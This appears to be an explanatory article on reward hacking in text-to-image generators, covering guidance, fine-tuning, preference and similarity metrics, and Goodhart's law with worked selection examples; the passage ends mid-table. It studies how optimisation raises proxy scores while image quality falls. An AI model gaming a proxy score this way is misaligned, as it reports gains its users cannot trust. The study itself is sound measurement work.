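# Detecting over-optimisation of image generators with a target reward and independent metrics

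## How are image generators optimised against a score?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces pictures from a written description, called the prompt. Its developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. They often then adjust it, or steer it while it runs, to raise its pictures' target score, which a program computes from each picture as a stand-in for beauty, faithfulness to the prompt or popular taste. The generator before this step is called the base model. Moderate optimisation can improve the pictures, but stronger optimisation can keep raising the target score while the pictures get worse. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking in many papers.

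### From noise to image

*An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2025) describes diffusion models and flow models as the state of the art for generating images. Both make a picture by removing noise. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to a real picture until only noise remains, and developers train the network to reverse this process. To generate a new image, a sampler starts from fresh noise and runs only the reverse process. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end, which saves a great deal of computation.

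The flow version is the easier one to write down. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, set the clock t at 1 for pure noise and 0 for the finished picture. Given the current noisy image x, the time and the prompt c, the network outputs a velocity v, which is a direction and rate of change for every pixel. The sampler takes a short step along it and asks for a new velocity:

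x_next = x + (t_next − t) · v(x, t, c)

Each step moves the image slightly towards the average of all the clean pictures that could be under the current noise. At the start that average is a blur, so the early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail. McAllister and colleagues use 40 steps. A diffusion model's network estimates a different quantity, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, and its sampler often adds new noise as it runs. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for converting either quantity into the other, so the difference matters little for what follows.

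The same prompt gives a different image when the starting noise changes. So the base model defines a probability distribution over images, p_base(x), for each prompt, and any kind of optimisation amounts to changing that distribution.

### Classifier-free guidance

Nearly every text-to-image system has one steering device in common. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without the conditioning information (here, the prompt) by deleting it at random from some of the training examples. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one (∅), and the sampler combines the two predictions:

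v_guided = v(x, ∅) + w · [v(x, c) − v(x, ∅)]

The multiplier w is the classifier-free guidance (CFG) scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompt-conditioned prediction, and above 1 it moves the prediction further in the direction the prompt changes it. Each step favours images that are much more likely with the prompt than without it, and a larger w strengthens that preference. Ho and Salimans found that increasing guidance improves the quality of individual images but reduces variety across the set.

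This formula uses no outside score. An older method, classifier guidance, used one by pushing each step along the gradient of an image classifier. Ho and Salimans pointed out that this resembles an adversarial attack, a deliberate attempt to fool the classifier. They asked whether the method did well on the usual quality measures, which also rely on classifiers, only because it fooled them. Removing the classifier from the sampler resolved the concern about gradients, but someone still has to pick w, and if they pick it using a score, the images again depend on that score.

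### Where a reward can act

McAllister and colleagues explain that developers use scores as measurable stand-ins for goals, such as more beautiful images or more expressive lighting, that no one can write as a formula to optimise. A reward model is a function r(x, c) that takes an image x, and often its prompt c, and returns a number to maximise. It can be simple arithmetic, such as the negative of the image's file size after JPEG compression. More often it is a preference model, a network such as ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2 trained on people's choices between pairs of images.

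Developers can apply such a function at four places.

**Fine-tuning through the reward's gradient.** If the reward model is differentiable, its gradient gives the small change to each pixel that would raise the score. Backpropagation through the sampling steps then converts this into changes to the generator's weights. Gradients through many steps are unstable, and the methods differ mainly in which steps they backpropagate through. ReFL picks one at random, for example, while DRaFT uses the last few.

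**Reinforcement learning** needs only the value of the reward, so the reward can be a file size or a person's verdict. Flow-GRPO, McAllister and colleagues' main baseline, generates a group of images per prompt with small random perturbations at every step. It then trains the network towards the perturbations behind images with above-average rewards for the group and away from those behind images with below-average rewards. McAllister and colleagues' own method generates two close variants from the same starting noise and shifts the velocities along both paths towards the better variant, in proportion to the difference in reward.

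**Gradient guidance** leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds an adjustment at each sampling step. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) defines this adjustment as λ times the gradient of the reward r(x̂, c), where x̂ is the network's current prediction of the clean image. The reward is computed on this prediction because a reward model can't sensibly judge the noisy image. The multiplier λ is called the reward-guidance scale and is separate from the CFG scale.

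**Best of n.** The crudest method generates n images and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can still be effective. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) tested it by prompting the generator FLUX.1 for a roadside diner with a neon sign reading ECLIPSE. The reward was a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that the sign was clearly legible. The average reward was 0.78 for a single unguided picture, 0.86 for the better of two, and about 0.90 for the best of eight or sixteen. These averages were estimated from only 20 pictures, but one would expect the gains to shrink once good candidates are common.

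### The tilted distribution

These methods look unalike, but the literature measures them against the same ideal. It keeps the base model's distribution and reweights it, so that images with a higher reward become more probable:

p_tilt(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the positive number β sets how strongly reward counts. Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce either of two pictures, and one scores a point higher. The tilted distribution produces the higher-scoring picture about 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1.

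The formula is the exact answer to a natural question: which distribution earns the most reward without straying too far from the base model? The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence, KL(p‖p_base), the average of log[p(x)/p_base(x)] over images drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The objective is then

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p‖p_base)

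where E_p means the average over images drawn from p. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that p_tilt maximises this with a Lagrange multiplier. There is also a proof that needs only the definitions. Write out the divergence of any candidate p from the tilted distribution:

KL(p‖p_tilt) = KL(p‖p_base) − E_p[r(x)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p‖p_tilt)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p_tilt, so the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser.

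An image that the base model would almost never produce needs a very large reward to become common. Therefore, p_base suppresses strange images that the reward model overrates, but this effect weakens as β decreases.

### Four settings, one quantity

Optimisation strength means how hard the target is pushed, and β is its cleanest expression. The other settings do the same work less directly.

Jin and colleagues show that the penalty strength β can be adjusted even after training. They use the CFG formula, but replace the empty-prompt prediction with the base model's prediction and the prompted prediction with the fine-tuned model's. If fine-tuning has reached its ideal distribution, p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β), then mixing with weight w gives p_base(x) · exp(w·r(x)/β), which is the same distribution with β/w in place of β. Setting w = 2 therefore halves the penalty with no further training. They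 tested this on a one-dimensional toy model with a two-peaked distribution, and the samples closely matched the predicted curves.

The number of training steps matters because fine-tuning starts at the base model and moves away from it gradually. With no KL penalty, the objective is reward alone, and its optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring images. The model doesn't reach that optimum because somebody stops the run first. McAllister and colleagues add that long training does a second kind of damage, because qualities the reward ignores can drift and the random part of each update accumulates. A reward for legible lettering, for example, may let the rest of the picture deteriorate. In their experiments, Flow-GRPO began to produce artifacts after extended training. They regard KL penalties and multiple rewards as partial remedies.

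*Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact result for the reward-guidance scale. It analyses a form of guidance that always moves in the direction of fastest local improvement, and proves that scale λ raises the expected reward by λΓ and creates a KL divergence of λ²Γ/2, where Γ measures how steeply the expected reward responds to changes along the sampling path. Each unit of reward gained therefore adds an average of λ/2 units of divergence, a ratio that grows with the scale. This divergence is between whole sampling paths, and the divergence between the finished images can be no larger. The theorem covers the ideal procedure, but practical guidance has to estimate its gradients from a few samples, and some common estimators apply stronger guidance than the tilt prescribes.

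The number of candidates works the same way, though best of n does not sample the tilted distribution exactly. Choosing among n independent draws can multiply the probability of any given image by at most n, which limits the KL divergence to log n, a small shift of about 2.8 for n = 16. Some methods instead choose among candidates repeatedly during sampling, so the limit grows with the number of steps. *CoDe* (2025) compares images made by one such method, SVDD, with a reward for compressibility and 20, 30, 40 and 100 candidates. The larger numbers gave degenerate images that roughly kept the colours of a reference picture but lost the content of the prompt and no longer resembled natural images.

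### When optimisation becomes over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising the target score past the point where the images stop improving. Xie and colleagues describe the symptom as a loss of diversity and quality, while Dandapanthula and Boffi speak of lost fidelity to the distribution that the base model learned. The second description is easier to treat mathematically, but it is not quite equivalent to the first. Optimisation is meant to move the generator away from the base model, and a generator that has moved a long way may simply be better. KL divergence measures how far it has moved but not whether its images got worse. A generator that samples the tilted distribution perfectly can still be over-optimised, because with a flawed reward and a small enough β, that distribution itself consists of bad images.

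The problem is easy to see with a deliberately silly reward such as blueness, which is the average over all pixels of the blue value minus the red and green values. This score doesn't depend on the prompt. With values between 0 and 1, a pure blue picture scores 1 and a pure yellow one scores −2. An all-black picture scores 0, which is higher than most photographs score.

Takakura and colleagues applied this reward to the prompt "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion", which describes nearly the opposite of a blue picture. Guidance raised the average blueness of Stable Diffusion's pictures from −0.72 to −0.12, a large gain, though a black rectangle would still score higher. They also plotted blueness against ImageReward, which they used as a rough check on whether the pictures still fitted the prompt, and found a trade-off between the two.

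Dandapanthula and Boffi show such a trade in FLUX.1, which they steered towards blueness on a prompt for a rococo scene with an artist and candles. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 50 produced a flat blue image with no artist or candles. On another prompt, for a fox in a sweater, a scale of 100 washed the orange out of the fox's fur. The evidence is visual, with four images per setting. When they weakened the guidance in the early steps, when the layout forms, the images were still very blue but showed the artist in warm candlelight.

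## What do the similarity and preference metrics measure?

Bad images that would score well on blueness are easy to predict from its formula. Most scores used in practice come from neural networks with millions or billions of learned weights, so their weaknesses are harder to predict. The best clues are the network's inputs, its training data, and the formula that turns its output into a score.

### CLIPScore

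CLIP similarity measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The version used in *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and produces one embedding of 512 numbers for the whole image and another for the text. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web to raise the similarity between an image and its own caption and lower it for mismatched pairs.

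Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Write e_x for the embedding of image x and e_c for that of prompt c. Then

cos(e_x, e_c) = (e_x · e_c) / (‖e_x‖ ‖e_c‖)

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(e_x, e_c), 0)

Suppose the embeddings have only three numbers each, with e_x = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and e_c = (2, −1, 1), which has length 2.45. Their dot product is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, so the cosine is 2/(3 × 2.45) = 0.27 and the CLIPScore is 0.68. A text with the opposite embedding, (−2, 1, −1), has a cosine of −0.27, so the floor sets its CLIPScore to zero.

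The highest possible CLIPScore is 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment* (2025) points out, but real scores are much lower. Hessel and colleagues observed cosine similarities between about 0 and 0.4, and multiplied them by 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1.

CLIPScore was built to grade captions for existing photographs, whereas research on image generators uses it to grade different images against a fixed text. One test from the original paper is still informative for this use. It compared correct captions with versions that had one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption in 87.2% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So CLIPScore is fairly good at detecting whether the right kinds of things are in the picture.

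Word order, counting and spatial relations are harder for CLIPScore to measure. Ghosh (2023), in *GenEval*, calls it a holistic measure that is unsuited to fine-grained analysis, probably because its formula reduces the whole picture to one embedding, with no step that counts objects or compares their positions. "A cat chasing three dogs" and "three dogs chasing a cat" contain the same words, so the score can separate them only if the text network has learned to encode their order. Training does little to encourage this, because detecting a cat and some dogs is usually enough to match a photograph with its caption among thousands of unrelated ones.

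CLIPScore can also fall when a picture gets richer. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, explain this with an approximation from information theory:

CLIP similarity ≈ I(x; c) / √(I(c) · I(x))

I(x) and I(c) are the amounts of information in the image and the prompt, and I(x; c) is the amount they share. Suppose a prompt holds 4 units of information, and an image holds 16 units that include all 4. The ratio is 4/√(16 × 4) = 0.5. If the image gains 20 units of detail that the prompt does not mention, the ratio drops to 4/√(36 × 4) = 0.33, though the image still shows everything in the prompt. The ratio is a heuristic and does not follow from the cosine formula. Ba and colleagues paired images from ordinary prompts with images from prompts that a language model had elaborated. CLIP scored the elaborated image higher in only 52.8% of pairs,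 close to chance. They labelled the elaborated image as better because of how they had produced it, so the result depends on the assumption that elaborated prompts produce better images.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

A second popular score ignores the prompt altogether. LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, needed a way to pick attractive pictures out of billions. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the result as a model that predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Its input is the embedding from CLIP's image network, in the larger version ViT-L/14, and its formula is linear:

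a(x) = m · e_x + b

The weights m and the constant b are learned in training and then stay fixed. The formula has nearly the same form as CLIP similarity, with one fixed direction, m, in place of the prompt's embedding. It doesn't include the prompt, so, as *ReNO* (2024) notes, an image gets the same score whatever text produced it. The formula also doesn't restrict the output to between 1 and 10.

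Schuhmann also tried non-linear models. Some had slightly lower prediction errors, but Schuhmann kept the linear one because the images it ranked highest looked best to the team.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's training data in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. About 60% of the 428,632 images are photographs from an English-language competition website, collected in 2012. Another 34% are early AI-generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, and 6% are logo images rated by 18 volunteers. The competition's voters judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, while the other raters judged pictures without a theme, but the predictor learned from all the ratings as if they measured the same thing.

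Taylor and colleagues then scored about 330,000 artworks. Realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits scored highest. In the WikiArt collection, 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted Parisian street scenes, scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Only one of 762 works by Pablo Picasso did, and no abstract painting reached 6. A generator could therefore raise its score on this metric by producing glossy street scenes when asked for abstract art.

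By January 2026 LAION had not released a replacement, but others had. *AesRM* (2026) describes ArtiMuse, a fine-tuned vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). The model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the score is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if it assigns a 50% probability to each of the ratings 6 and 8, the score is 7. Ba and colleagues trained another image-only scorer, HP, on their own ranked images.

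### Learning from people's choices

Preference models such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 learn from examples that each consist of a prompt, two images made for it and a person's choice between them. Liu and colleagues set out the standard way to turn choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of choosing image x₁ over image x₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

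P(x₁ beats x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)]))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training then adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the examples:

loss = −log P(chosen image beats rejected image)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen image scores one point higher than the other image and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training changes the network more when its prediction is wrong than when it is right.

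The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and it can vary between prompts because both images in a pair share a prompt. If an image from a castle prompt scores 0.5 and one from a teapot prompt scores 0.2, that does not show that the castle is the better picture.

**ImageReward.** Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators to rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. The annotators considered faithfulness to the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness, so a single score covers all three. The model starts from BLIP, another network trained on images and text. It combines features of the image and the prompt through cross-attention, which lets parts of one influence how the network processes the other, and a small final network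 outputs the score. The score has no fixed limits and can be negative; in the paper's comparison of six generators, the averages ran from −1.24 to 0.26. On unseen prompts, ImageReward agreed with the annotators' choices 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%).

**PickScore** keeps CLIP's structure, with separate embeddings for image and text, but changes its weights. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people generated images from their own prompts and picked the one they liked better. They trained PickScore on 583,747 of these choices. Users could also declare a tie, and for ties the training loss is smallest when the two images' scores are equal. The score is the dot product of the image and text embeddings times a learned constant, and typical values are a little above 20.

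PickScore matched the users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the research team. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the experts did not know what the users had in mind, and the gap is only about a dozen choices out of 500 test examples. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that, compared with plain CLIP, PickScore often favours the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt.

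**HPSv2.** Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected broader data for *Human Preference Score v2*. Their 798,090 human choices cover images from nine generators as well as real photographs. They used ChatGPT to remove style words from users' prompts, since 28.5% of the prompts in their main source contained "artstation", the name of an art website. The score is 100 times the dot product of the prompt and image embeddings, and the generators they tested averaged between about 23 and 28. According to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), HPSv2 and PickScore both start from the OpenCLIP-H network.

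On its own test set, HPSv2 agreed with human choices 83.3% of the time, while two people agreed 78.1% of the time. The 83.3% is probably slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings to maximise accuracy on that test set. They also acknowledge that all the choices came from 57 annotators, that the prompts neglect logos and graphic design, and that they did not study image resolution.

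**HPSv3** (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion weights. Its dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes images from newer generators and high-quality photographs. The photographs were chosen with an aesthetic predictor, so an older metric helped to define the top of the quality range.

HPSv3 also changes the loss. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score, and the predicted probability that people prefer one image to another is averaged over both score distributions. If one image leads by one point and each score has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction drops from 73% to about 68%. The model can therefore make less confident predictions for pairs on which people disagree. The new loss raised accuracy on the new test set only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. A CLIP model trained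 on the same data reached 63.5%, so most of the improvement came from the larger network. The generators' average scores ranged from −0.24 to 10.55, so a one-point difference in HPSv3 is not equivalent to a one-point difference in HPSv2.

Ma and colleagues also report how often each scorer agreed with people on four test sets, in per cent:

| Scorer | HPSv3 test | HPSv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
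|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

The columns are not comparable. Some test sets contain closer pairs than others, and random guessing scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because it gives partial credit for ties. Within a column, the scorers built for that data tend to do well. Older scorers do much worse on the newest images, where HPSv2 falls to 65.3% and plain CLIP to chance.

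The aesthetic predictor scored 76.8% on the HPSv2 test without using the prompt, beating ImageReward, which does use it. Most of the human choices in the test must therefore have been predictable from the images' appearance alone. This makes a high rate of agreement with people weak evidence that a scorer checks images carefully against the prompt.

### Checking the prompt piece by piece

Other metrics test whether an image meets specific requirements in the prompt. For a prompt such as "a photo of two dogs", GenEval runs an object detector that outlines and labels the objects in the image. A program then checks that there are exactly two dogs. The program can also use the outlines to compare positions, and another model checks colours. *RAISE* (2026) describes GenEval as having 553 prompts in six categories: single objects, two objects, counting, colours, position, and matching attributes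 to the right objects. Each image passes or fails, and the score is the average pass rate, from 0 to 1. *ReNO* follows the usual practice of generating images from four random seeds.

GenEval tests only what CLIPScore handles badly. Its prompts are short and simple, it doesn't measure beauty, and a badly drawn dog still counts if the detector labels it a dog. *RAISE* reports an overall score of 0.94, which leaves little room for improvement, and some of the remaining failures are the detector's mistakes. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. That audit covered only the failures, so it doesn't estimate how many bad images pass. *EPIC* relies mainly on the successor, GenEval 2, released in 2025.

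Vision-language models can answer questions about a much wider range of prompts. VQAScore asks such a model whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and takes the probability of the answer "yes" as the score:

VQAScore = P("yes" | image, question containing the prompt)

The model processes the picture and the whole sentence together, so it is more likely than CLIP to detect who is chasing whom. But it still outputs only one number, which does not show which part of the prompt the image fails to match.

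Splitting the prompt into several questions solves that. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses this approach on the OneIG-Bench benchmark, where some questions depend on others. For example, asking whether the hat is red only makes sense if there is a hat. The paper reports the results separately for two judges, the vision-language models Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B.

A vision-language model can also grade the image directly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes UnifiedReward as a fine-tuned model of this type that analyses the image and then outputs a score for both quality and faithfulness to the prompt. The written analysis makes the score easier to inspect, though it may not be what actually produced the score. Direct grades can also be coarse, and UnifiedReward often gave two images the same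 score in Hong and colleagues' tests.

### Comparing one image with another

Image-to-image metrics compare a generated image with a reference image, such as the base model's output for the same prompt and starting noise. CLIP-I is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the two images. The DINO score is the same calculation with embeddings from DINO, a network trained on images without captions or labels. (Grounding DINO, which some researchers use as a reward, is an object detector.) CLIP was trained to match images with captions, so it can give similar embeddings to two different dogs that fit the same description. DINO is more sensitive to the differences between the dogs because it wasn't trained on captions.

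LPIPS measures distance, so lower means more alike, and identical images score zero. It passes both pictures through a network and compares the internal features at several layers, position by position. Writing f_l for the features at layer l, scaled to a standard length, and m_l for learned weights, the distance is

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l average over positions of ‖m_l ⊙ (f_l(x) − f_l(y))‖²

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The weights come from people's judgements of which images look alike, as Wu and colleagues mention. Because the comparison goes position by position, shifting an object sideways can raise LPIPS even when the picture is just as good.

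All three measure how much an image has changed, not its quality. As with KL divergence, a large change may be an improvement.

### Why the points do not add up

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, scored several generators on five metrics. These are the averages for two of them without any reward optimisation:

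| Metric | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 23.48 | 29.71 | 6.23 |
| PickScore | 20.72 | 22.33 | 1.61 |
| CLIPScore | 28.98 | 29.46 | 0.48 |
| VQAScore | 70.36 | 83.94 | 13.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.015 | 1.105 | 1.09 |

These differences don't show which quality improved most, because the metrics use different scales. VQAScore is a probability multiplied by 100, while ImageReward has no fixed scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an ImageReward lead of 1.09 points corresponds to winning about 75% of comparisons, which is substantial. Yet in a plain average of the five metrics, VQAScore would contribute 59% of the total gain and ImageReward less than 5%, only because of the choice of units. Multiplying ImageReward by 100 would make its share the larger of the two.

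The same metric can be reported on different scales. The CLIPScores in this table are evidently 100 times the cosine similarity, so 29.46 would be about 0.74 on Hessel and colleagues' scale. Some papers likewise report HPSv2 as 0.30 instead of 30.

One remedy is to divide each gain by the metric's standard deviation over the base model's images, which puts the gains in common units. An average would still count similar evidence twice, since PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices. A win rate, the share of prompts on which one method's image scores above another's, avoids the problem of units because it depends only on the order of the scores. However, it ignores the size of each difference, so a method with a tiny lead on every prompt has a win rate of 100%.

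The metrics also overlap in their backbones, the pretrained networks they start from, which makes some of them likely to share errors:

| Metric | What it measures | Uses the prompt? | Backbone | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Overall match between image and text | Yes | CLIP ViT-B/32 in the original | 400 million web images with captions |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Average visual appeal | No | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 428,632 rated images, mostly photographs |
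| ImageReward | Annotators' overall preference | Yes | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons |
| PickScore | App users' preference | Yes | OpenCLIP-H | 583,747 comparisons |
| HPSv2 | Annotators' overall preference | Yes | OpenCLIP-H | 798,090 comparisons |
| HPSv3 | Annotators' overall preference | Yes | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million comparisons |
| GenEval | Objects, counts, colours and positions | Yes, from a fixed set | Mask2Former detector | Photographs with labelled objects |
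| VQAScore | Probability that the image fits the prompt | Yes | Vision-language model | Questions and answers about images |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and fit to the prompt | Yes | Vision-language model | Human preference data |
| CLIP-I | Similarity of content to a reference image | No | CLIP image network | Web images with captions |
| DINO score | Similarity to a reference image, including finer visual detail | No | DINO | Images without labels |
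| LPIPS | Perceptual distance from a reference image | No | Image-classification network | Labelled images, then human similarity judgements |

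## Why does a higher target score not show that the images are better?

An optimiser is designed to raise its target score, so a rise shows that the optimiser works, even if the score has nothing to do with quality. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning raised a generator's average score from −0.94 to 5.06, and the paper concludes only that training can optimise the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that optimising a language model against a fixed reward model almost always raises the reward model's score, but not always the true score.

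Suppose the target score were a random number attached to each image. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 images would still raise the score a lot, but the chosen images would be no better than the rest. A real score partly reflects quality and partly reflects error, and optimisation raises both parts.

### How selection exaggerates quality

Write an image's target score P as its true quality U plus an error E:

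P = U + E

Suppose that, across the base model's images for a prompt, U and E are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviations σ_U and σ_E. Then P is also Gaussian, with variance σ_P² = σ_U² + σ_E².

Now generate n images and keep the one with the highest P. Let m_n be the average value of the largest of n draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. On average, selection raises the target score by

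gain in P = m_n · σ_P

To find how much of this is quality, split U into a part proportional to P and a remainder R:

U = kP + R, where k = σ_U²/σ_P²

This choice of k makes R uncorrelated with P, because the covariance of U with P is σ_U², and so is the covariance of kP with P. For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so selecting images by P leaves the average of R at zero. The gain in quality is therefore k times the gain in P:

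gain in U = m_n · σ_U²/σ_P

With n = 16 and both variances equal to 1, σ_P = 1.41. The target score rises by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50, but quality rises by only 1.77/1.41 = 1.25, because the other half of the gain is error.

A less accurate target score can rise more. If the error variance is 9 instead of 1, σ_P = 3.16. The target score then rises by 5.58 but quality rises by only 0.56, so choosing between the two runs by target score would select the one with lower quality.

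In the first example, a second metric on the same scale, Q = U + F, would rise by 1.25 on average if its error F is independent of both U and E. That is the true gain in quality, which is why an independent metric is so useful. If F is correlated with E, Q also overstates the gain.

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, ran this kind of selection on a real generator, FLUX.1-dev, with about 96 candidates for each of 200 prompts. Choosing by the LAION aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.69. Choosing by CLIPScore raised it to 0.82 and lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. A vision-language model that was not used for selection also graded the images out of 100, and its average grade rose from 84.3 to about 86 in both cases. The selected images were therefore probably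 somewhat better overall, though neither target score showed the small drop in the other. The drops were small because every candidate came from the unchanged base model.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

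*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the law with the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Gaussian errors produce only a very weak version, in which the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring candidates falls towards zero extremely slowly.

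In the example with equal variances, the correlation between target score and quality is 0.71 across all images but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by target score. So a preference model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of images overstates how well it ranks images selected for their high scores.

Even so, average quality never falls in the Gaussian model, because each extra point of P still brings k points of U. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same result and notes that if this were the only effect, quality would always rise with the target score. In the paper's experiments on language models, quality rose and then fell, so the Gaussian model must leave out some other effect.

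### What makes quality fall

One possibility is that the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. For a crude example, suppose that one image in 1,000 contains an accidental pattern that adds 100 points to its target score, whatever its quality. Everything else stays as in the example with equal variances. The average gains are then:

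| Candidates | Target gain, no glitch | Quality gain, no glitch | Target gain, with glitch | Quality gain, with glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 21 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 65 | 0.97 |

With 16 candidates, the glitch rarely affects which image is selected. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has it. When one does, the selected image has the glitch and is of roughly ordinary quality, so selection has started to do harm even though the target score is at its highest.

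El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for errors that follow a heavy-tailed power law when quality is bounded. As selection becomes stricter, the quality of the chosen candidates rises, then falls back to the average for unselected candidates. In the case they plot, the standard deviation of the errors is 1/256 that of quality, so the measure and the goal are almost perfectly correlated before selection. A high correlation on ordinary images therefore doesn't guarantee that selecting for a higher target score will produce better images.

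A KL penalty may not stop the target score from rising without a gain in quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no gain in quality. It can do this by producing outputs with enormous reward errors slightly more often. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two language reward models looked light-tailed, so heavy tails may not be the usual cause of declining quality, though they did not test image reward models.

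Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality also can't explain why optimised images become worse than the base model's. In the limit, they only return quality to its original average. For quality to fall below that average, large errors must be more common among bad images. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which average quality falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise finds that whether optimisation destroys the goal can depend on how the errors are related to it. Blueness has large errors among bad images, since its highest score goes to a plain blue rectangle, even though its values are bounded and so have no heavy tail.

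For a learned reward model, such errors can arise when optimisation produces images unlike its training data. Suppose an image's quality depends on its colour saturation s through the formula U = 2s − s², which peaks at s = 1. The training images have saturations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model fits a straight line to them, P = s + 1/6. In that range the line is an excellent approximation, with a correlation of 0.97. Beyond it, the two separate:

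| Saturation | Target score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
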